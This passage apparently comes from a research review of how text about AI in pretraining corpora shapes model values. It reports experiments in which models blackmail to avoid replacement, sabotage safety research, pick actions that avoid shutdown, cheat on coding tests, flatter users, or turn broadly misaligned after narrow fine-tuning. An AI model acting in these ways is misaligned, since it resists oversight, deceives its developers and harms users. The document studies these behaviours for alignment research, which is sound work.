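Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such descriptions by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtraining them on 50 billion tokens. The models' training data differed only in its text about AI. For one model, they used keywords to filter out documents about AI, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For others, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens.

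The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios from articles and podcasts, averaging about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The 1,503 textbook scenarios had no matching documents.

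The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the result after post-training on example answers and preferences, with an instruction to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, matching documents | Base model, held-out scenarios | Post-trained, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
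| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned examples after midtraining only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned examples after midtraining only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

When Tice and colleagues added text about AI throughout training, aligned examples lowered the base models' share of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while misaligned examples raised it by only 6. They conclude that adding good examples works far better than removing bad ones. Their aligned documents often show an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, which a model can't learn from a filtered corpus.

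However, the large asymmetry depends on when the documents appeared in training. When they appeared only in midtraining, aligned examples lowered the share by 39 points and misaligned ones raised it by about 22. When they appeared after midtraining, in a final billion tokens that were half synthetic, the changes were 44 and 29 points. Aligned examples still had more effect, but the ratio between the two effects fell from about 6 to 1.5.

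The models that received synthetic text throughout training were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of it, eleven times as much as the others, yet their choices changed less. A model that already predicts such documents well may change little when trained on more of them at the end of training, when text seems to have the most influence. Frequency matching predicts these results poorly. For every matching scenario, the model with misaligned examples throughout was trained on thousands of documents in which the AI chose the misaligned action, but it chose that action only half the time.

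The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect a bias towards one answer position. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. A model that chose by position on four-fifths of the questions, and took the aligned action in three-quarters of the rest, would score 45%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias. Its score therefore shows only that it had at most a weak preference for behaving well, not that ordinary web text makes a model prefer misbehaviour. The 74% and 1% scores are too far from 50% to have this problem.

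The filter also removed many documents on software, biology and military matters, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed solely to removing stories about dangerous AI. On a personality test, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on negative traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how AI systems behave and so answered closer to chance.

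### After post-training

The benefit of aligned examples persisted after post-training. The model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 13% and 35%.

The opposite effect didn't always last. The model with misaligned examples throughout training started above the unfiltered model and ended below it, at 21%. Tice and colleagues compare this with Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained on some toxic forum posts was easier to detoxify. That may be the explanation, but then the models that saw misaligned examples only late in training should also have benefited, and they stayed well above the unfiltered model. Perhaps the benefit requires many such documents, since these models had seen far fewer. The drop could also be due to chance, because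 the researchers trained each model only once and their error margins cover only differences in the wording and order of the questions.

An earlier version of the study, which readers discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *Alignment Pretraining*, used about a tenth as much synthetic text. It also found that misaligned examples in midtraining had a lasting effect (60% against 46% after post-training, with no system prompt). In that version, further fine-tuning on harmless questions and code returned some models to their misalignment rates from before post-training, which suggested that post-training only hid what the models had learned in pretraining. The revised study did not reproduce this result. With about six times as much of this fine-tuning, misalignment rates stayed at their post-training levels.

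The advantage of 9% over 34% also depends on a weak baseline. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to two ordinary open models of similar size. With the same instruction, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and Olmo 3 13%. The comparison is rough because these models were trained differently and are much better at mathematics than the experimental ones. Still, it shows that a model can reach the same score without millions of documents about well-behaved AI. Adding those documents also lowered the experimental models' average score on seven ability tests by two to four points.

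### What a choice between two options leaves out

Picking the aligned option shows that a model can predict which action an AI should take, or which one the documents describe. The model may act differently when it has to plan, use tools and notice a dilemma on its own. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for such tests.

The held-out scenarios only partly guard against overfitting. No documents were based on them, but the same model wrote them in the same format and about the same kinds of risk as the other scenarios. One reader of the earlier version guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the questions. Two of the study's results give this some support. Long fictional stories about admirable AI characters worked much less well than the documents based on the test scenarios, and those documents hardly changed the models'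 scores on general traits such as agreeableness. The researchers reply that the stories contain much less information about AI behaviour per token, which could also explain why they worked less well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then received fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often, and the copy trained on misaligned documents chose it least often. The differences were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three copies chose the aligned action much more often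 than those models did.

On more realistic tests, the pattern disappeared. In conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on misaligned documents did best. When the models acted as agents, such as on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores.

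OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The experiment used only 340 million tokens of documents, with no ordinary text mixed in, and a larger or better corpus might have worked. It is still the closest thing to a replication so far, and it supports the narrow effect on similar questions much better than a general effect on behaviour.

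One exception was a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. There the model trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents, and the third model did worst. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied similar behaviour in Claude 4 models. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded it, whether it had spread from training on other tasks, or whether safety training had left a gap that expectations from pretraining filled. Misbehaviour fell as reinforcement learning went on, which counts against the first two explanations. They believe the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way a science fiction story would go.

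Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this view to some extent. It suggests that safety training had improved one character more than others, but it doesn't show that the bad behaviour came from fiction. More direct evidence comes from training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems. This significantly reduced both the blackmail and similar misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or sabotage. Stories may have worked better here than in Tice and colleagues' experiment because the test reads like a story, although the models were also different.

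### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer a broader account of why descriptions matter, the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a person's words requires some grasp of their beliefs and aims. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what an AI assistant does. The underlying program is more like an author, so a statement about the Assistant's goals is not a statement about the program, just as a statement about Hamlet's goals is not a statement about Shakespeare.

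In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule. If an example shows the Assistant giving answer y to prompt x, then

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) · P(persona)

Training a model to give a particular answer moves it towards the characters likely to give that answer. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into code, and the models began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world.

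Suppose that before this training a model gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. A competent programmer inserts a serious flaw in 0.1% of answers, a careless one in 10% and a malicious one in 50%. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is 34%. After three, it is 93%, because a careless programmer is much less likely than a malicious one to write three flawed answers. If the user asks for insecure code, all three would write it, so the probabilities don't change. This is consistent with experiments in which adding such a request to the training prompts, which developers call inoculation prompting, prevented the broad misalignment.

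These numbers are invented, and one critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that other numbers would lead to the opposite prediction. Most people who write insecure code are just unskilled, so supporters could also have claimed it as evidence if the models had stayed harmless. Marks and colleagues reply that the flaws in the training data were mostly too blatant to look like ordinary mistakes, and that the theory only predicts more malice than before. They add that openly malicious behaviour remains rare in these models. Their reply answers the critic's point about base rates, but the rarity of malice is a problem for the strict Bayesian version of the theory, because many flawed examples in a row should have made malice almost certain. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version too strong.

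In another experiment, models trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, they gave the number of US states as 38. The direction of the change was predictable because old bird names are more common in old books, and even the critic found this case difficult to reinterpret.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect under more realistic conditions, in which teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues, who did this work, found that ordinary alignment training made the model behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks. Training it on documents that separated cheating from bad character removed the broader misalignment. What a corpus implies about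 an action can therefore change what a model learns from performing it. Such documents apparently have to address the connection between the action and bad character, because Tice and colleagues found that their general examples of aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

A model's descriptions of itself can also pass on misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a version of the model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The original model became misaligned too, mainly in agentic tests, while training it on its own self-reports had no similar effect. The misalignment may have spread through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's text through patterns unrelated to its meaning, rather than through the content of the self-reports.

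Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and began its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a misaligned AI in a well-known thought experiment. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it almost certainly came from text about AI. But the researchers supplied the premise that a secret goal existed. The example shows what kind of text the model drew on for a plausible ending and gives no evidence that it pursued such a goal elsewhere.

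### Evidence from inside the models

If post-training selects an existing character, the base model should already have features that represent that character's traits, and several studies have found that it does. Wang and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues describe, identified a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how much the model misbehaved. In pretraining text, it was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), classifiers could detect emotion from the activations of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones.

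These results show that post-training reuses much of what a model learned in pretraining, which any theory of fine-tuning might predict. They may also exaggerate the reuse because, as Marks and colleagues point out, features learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find them more often. Some features appear only after post-training, including ones related to refusal, but in one study these new features made up less than 1% of the total.

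### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas help explain how AI systems behave, but unsure how much they leave unexplained. One extreme possibility is that the model has no aims of its own and merely runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs an application. The other is that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, if a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the model would mislead its users although none of its characters is dishonest, and studying the characters would not reveal the deception.

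One experiment counts against the view that a post-trained model is only a predictor of text. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the message. When heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the underlying model has acquired preferences, or just that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters the model writes.

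Heavy reinforcement learning poses a bigger challenge, because it rewards successful behaviour whether or not any character in the corpus would have acted that way. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong discussion about AI far more capable than people, includes the argument that the parts of a model that predict human behaviour are of little use for reasoning beyond human ability, so training on such reasoning would strengthen other parts at their expense. A commenter on the persona selection post expects a more gradual change in which the Assistant remains but its traits shift. Its idea of honesty, for example, might come to allow any statement that helps to complete a task.

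Marks and colleagues accept that longer post-training could make models less like the characters in their corpora, but they give two reasons why it might not. Adapting an existing character may be easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Newer corpora also contain a lot of text about earlier assistants, which gives later models a character closer to the one they need. Marks and colleagues have the impression that the theory predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they report no measurement of this.

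The experiments on documents about AI had conflicting results. In OpenAI's tests, reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so the amount of reinforcement learning may not explain the difference. Training copies of one model on the same documents, then giving each copy a different amount of reinforcement learning, would show whether the documents' influence fades.

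## Choosing training data to give a model values

Developers who write training documents about well-behaved AI systems hope to specify the model's values through its data. Ordinary text specifies values badly because it mixes what people do, what they say they do and what they approve of. For example, a newspaper adds accounts of theft to the corpus even if it condemns every theft it reports, and it seldom reports that someone handed in a lost wallet.

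Suppose that the finder of a wallet returns it in 95% of advice columns, 50% of forum confessions and 20% of crime stories, and that these make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the relevant text. The finder then returns it in 44% of cases overall. This figure isn't the share of people who return wallets, the share who claim to, or the share who think they should. Nor would a model that matches frequencies within each context use it. The model's behaviour would depend on which contexts its own situation resembles:

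P(return) = Σ w(c)·r(c)

Here r(c) is the rate in context c, and w(c) is the weight the model gives to c. If an assistant's situation looks 80% like an advice column and 20% like a crime story, the model returns the wallet 80% of the time. If the split is even, it returns the wallet 58% of the time. A developer can try to change the rates by adding text in which characters behave well, or change the weights by teaching the model which character it is.

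### Comments in the assistant's voice

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments in the future assistant's voice to a corpus of 500 billion tokens, mostly ordinary documents. A classifier picked out the harmful documents, which held 5.5% of the tokens, and the researchers added a harmless sample of equal size. For each of these documents, a language model wrote a short first-person comment on the text up to a random point, citing articles from a constitution, a written list of the values the assistant should have. A special token marked the switch to the assistant's voice, and the same token later introduced the assistant's replies in conversation. About 10% of documents contained comments, which made up only 0.55% of the tokens.

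The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, only in its last stage, in both, or not at all. The early and late versions learned to predict the same tokens. They then trained every model on the same 300,000 example conversations, with answers written by a language model to express the constitution's values.

The researchers tested whether the values appeared in new situations by using moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model with early comments chose risky options such as deception about 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments. Late comments gave no such benefit. The models with early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the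 others ranked learning and creativity highest. The ranking isn't independent evidence, because both results come from the same dilemmas, and a model that puts truthfulness first will usually avoid the options that count as deception.

In a smaller experiment with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, early comments beat late ones by only about 4 points, compared with 19 in the larger one. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the pretraining budget. That may be right, but they tested only two sizes, with one training run of each kind. They also measured the probability a model gave to each option rather than what it did, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

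The result is surprising because late text had the most influence in so many other experiments. In Tice and colleagues' study, aligned examples worked at least as well late as early on the base models, even on scenarios without matching documents. Those examples closely resembled the test questions, whereas a comment on a web page does not. Late text may have more influence on behaviour close to the training examples, and early text on behaviour further away. The results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, fit this guess, since the models with late comments resisted them at least as well as the one with early comments only. No experiment has yet varied both timing and similarity.

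In smaller experiments, the wording of the comments mattered. Models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries scored about the same on a test of the constitution as a model trained without comments. The score was also about the same when the harmful documents were excluded from the loss but the comments on them were not. The model apparently had to learn to predict the harmful text as well as the comments to benefit from them. Li and colleagues' models similarly benefited from some exposure to toxic posts.

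### Connecting the voice to the assistant

A value in the corpus has little effect on the assistant unless post-training connects the two. When Minder and colleagues post-trained on the original answers to the prompts instead of answers written in the style of the comments, most of the improvement on the dilemmas did not appear. In terms of the formula above, pretraining had created a context with good rates, but ordinary post-training gave it little weight.

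Once the comments' voice was connected to the assistant, some of their content carried over too. The researchers repeated the post-training without any conversations that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, on average over five articles. The model without comments never cited it, because it had never encountered the article. Citing an article isn't the same as acting on it, but this shows that the assistant can use material seen only in pretraining.

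The values partly survived further training. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, every model did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. The models also lost their resistance to jailbreaks. On one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for all models.

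The method had few other drawbacks. It did not make models refuse many more harmless requests, though the larger models with late comments lost some general ability. The models with comments also lost the most jailbreak resistance when the researchers suppressed the activation direction associated with refusal. Minder and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer internal representation of harm may be easier to tamper with.

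### Documents and demonstrations

A developer can give a model a value by describing it in documents or by demonstrating it in answers to questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compares the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model, using about 2,500 examples of each. The documents resembled institutional reports. They presented concern for welfare as part of good decision-making and stated that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, but they contained no instruction to care about animals. The question-and-answer pairs showed an assistant giving compassionate answers. Another language model judged the trained models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The researchers then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

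| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row doesn't compare the formats fairly, because the model learned from 27 times as many tokens of documents (5.12 million) as of answers (0.19 million). The paper lists survival through later fine-tuning as a contribution, but the lead fell from 36 points to 6 and then to almost nothing.

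The last row is also odd because scores rose as the number of unrelated examples increased from 2,500 to 5,000, by 10 points for the model trained on question-and-answer pairs. Ordinary instructions contain little about animals, so part of the score must reflect skill at answering questions. In a separate test, generic instruction training raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The models may therefore still differ in values despite the final tie, or they may not differ at all.

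The scores may also be biased because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the model that wrote the documents. When three models wrote documents from identical templates, training on Gemini's gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. The researchers suggest that Gemini produced better data, but a judge that prefers answers in its own style would give the same result.

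The model's compassion extended from animals to people, whom the animal documents never mentioned. Training on these documents made the model more compassionate towards people than training on documents about urban density did. The difference remained statistically significant after later instruction training, though the test had only 15 questions and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They found no significant change in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to jailbreaks or a test of general ability.

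Tying the value to the assistant helped, as it did in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Documents stating that AI systems care about animals raised the score more than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI.

Kutasov and colleagues compared the formats with better controls. They wrote documents about the constitution that Anthropic uses to describe Claude's intended character, then turned each document into a question and an answer that lightly reworded the same text. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the questions and answers. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets models used to learning facts from documents, while an unfamiliar claim in a chat answer could teach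 a model that the assistant makes things up.

A model can know the constitution without holding its values. Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less in a test scenario. But they had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves, since they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

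### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The most direct way to teach a model good behaviour is to train it on examples of good behaviour in the situations where it now behaves badly. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three tests, one each for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated similar dilemmas and kept for training only the transcripts in which the AI behaved well.

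| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with better ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

To produce the data with better reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to care about honesty, openness and established rules when it wrote its answers, and removed this instruction before training. The answers discussed what was at stake instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave.

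A good action alone reveals little about the character behind it. Suppose a principled AI refuses to sabotage a rival in 99% of cases and an indifferent one refuses in 80%. One refusal favours the principled character by only 1.24 to 1. If the principled AI explains whom the sabotage would wrong in half its transcripts, and the indifferent one does so in 1%, one such explanation favours the principled character by 50 to 1, about as much as 18 refusals. These numbers are invented, and a strict Bayesian learner would still reach the right conclusion from 10,000 refusals alone, so the calculation suggests why reasons help but not how much.

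The advice data is the better test of whether values spread to new situations. In this data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. In the tests, the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act using tools. Training on the advice data matched the best result from training on dilemmas similar to the tests, with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour.

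However, the advice format had little effect on its own. Claude wrote a first answer to each question, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 further stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many of these stories were about ordinary conversations. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological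 content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

Training on situations close to the test can also hide misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. In situations far from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail tests would have considered the two models about equally safe.

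Anthropic has used these methods in every released model since Opus 4.5, but they haven't solved generalisation. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which now investigates real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is based on experience with much newer models than those in the published experiments.

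### Predicting what else will change

Training that instils the intended value may also shift others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned four Olmo and Qwen base models on one value at a time, using either preferences or example answers. For 49 trained values, they measured the effect on all 66 in 11,188 scenarios where two values would lead to different actions.

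If a model sides with a value in a share a of its scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise

A rise from 40% to 70% gives 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100%, and a fall from 40% to 20% gives −0.5. Two values conflict in each scenario, so a gain for one usually means a loss for another. A negative effect therefore indicates a change of priorities, which may or may not be harmful.

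Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the effects before training. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the activations a model produced when it acted on each value had a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. A developer who judges from a list of values which ones belong together is therefore relying on the kind of information that barely predicted the effects, and even the best method leaves most of the variation unexplained.

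Training a model to have good traits can have unwelcome side effects. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer led them to flatter users and make substantially more errors. Arora and others found that training on several beneficial values made models more inclined to validate whatever users said. Side effects can also be helpful. Other researchers found that training on specific good traits improved behaviour on many tests.

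The combination of values may matter too. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation that violated those values and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on sets whose values had similar activations were more likely to return to them (a correlation of 0.43). Sets whose values had similar descriptions showed no significant advantage. All this work used fine-tuning, and nobody has mapped the side effects of adding a single value to a pretraining corpus. Doing so would require a separate pretraining run for each value.

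### Values in the reward model

Developers often correct a model's values with a reward model. But the reward model is usually a pretrained language model fine-tuned on people's choices between answers, so it starts with whatever it learned in pretraining.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, or individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words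 for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama base models gave to these words, before any preference training. It can't be traced to particular documents, because the families also differ in design and their developers haven't published the corpora. The result shows that the difference is inherited from pretraining as a whole.

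To test whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It closed only with roughly 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did and still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's language abilities.

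This matters because pretraining can then influence the assistant twice, through its starting model and through the reward model. In the formula for preference training, π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. If the starting model prefers "freedom" to "love" by 1.5 to 1 and people like both equally, an unbiased reward model leaves the odds at 1.5. If the reward model has inherited a preference of 0.1 for "freedom", and β is 0.1, the odds rise to 4.1, so the reward model would strengthen the preference it was meant to correct. A reward model from a family with the opposite preference would weaken or reverse the starting model's preference, also for reasons unrelated to what people want.

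Christian and colleagues scored single words, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is weak evidence of how an assistant would handle a real conflict between them. Earlier work found similar patterns in multi-token answers. No one has yet trained assistants with these reward models and measured how much the difference affects their behaviour.

### Early text or later feedback

One argument for teaching values early is that pretraining covers far more situations than post-training can, so it has more opportunities to connect a value with the circumstances in which it applies. In situations that post-training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned before. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened when Claude treated the blackmail test as a dramatic story. Reward models can fall back on earlier learning in the same way. Minder and colleagues' results are the most direct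 support for teaching values early. Comments added early in training improved choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, but those added late did not. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% hardly affected those choices.

The case for feedback after pretraining is that the same text can be consistent with many different values. A story in which an AI tells the truth fits an AI that values honesty, one that fears getting caught and one that follows orders. Including the AI's reasons narrows the possibilities, but a model can learn to write those reasons without acting on them. A corpus also can't establish that its values are the right ones, just as Krestnikov's maths corpora gave the truth no advantage over a consistent false rule. Feedback is based on what the model does, including mistakes that no document author would have foreseen, and a developer can revise it without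 repeating pretraining.

OpenAI's midtraining experiment is the best evidence for this side. Training on aligned or misaligned documents made little consistent difference on realistic tests, while reinforcement learning without any safety training improved behaviour on every conversational test except blackmail. OpenAI also says that documents about alignment might make a model better at recognising tests, which would mean some of their apparent benefit isn't real. But the experiment used only one set of documents and added them late, so it is stronger evidence against that approach than against instilling values early in general.

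Feedback also under-determines a model's values. A grader who sees an honest answer can't tell whether the model values honesty or has learned what graders reward, and no set of graded answers covers every situation. Under-determination is therefore an argument against relying on either text or feedback alone. The two positions differ on which kind of training determines the model's behaviour in situations that neither the text nor the feedback covered.

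The decisive test would be to use reinforcement learning that rewards behavior in conflict with the values in the corpus. Kutasov and colleagues used rewards that agreed with their documents, and OpenAI's rewards were mostly unrelated to them. Minder and colleagues, who used no reinforcement learning, list its effect on their method as an open problem and note that some developers already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.
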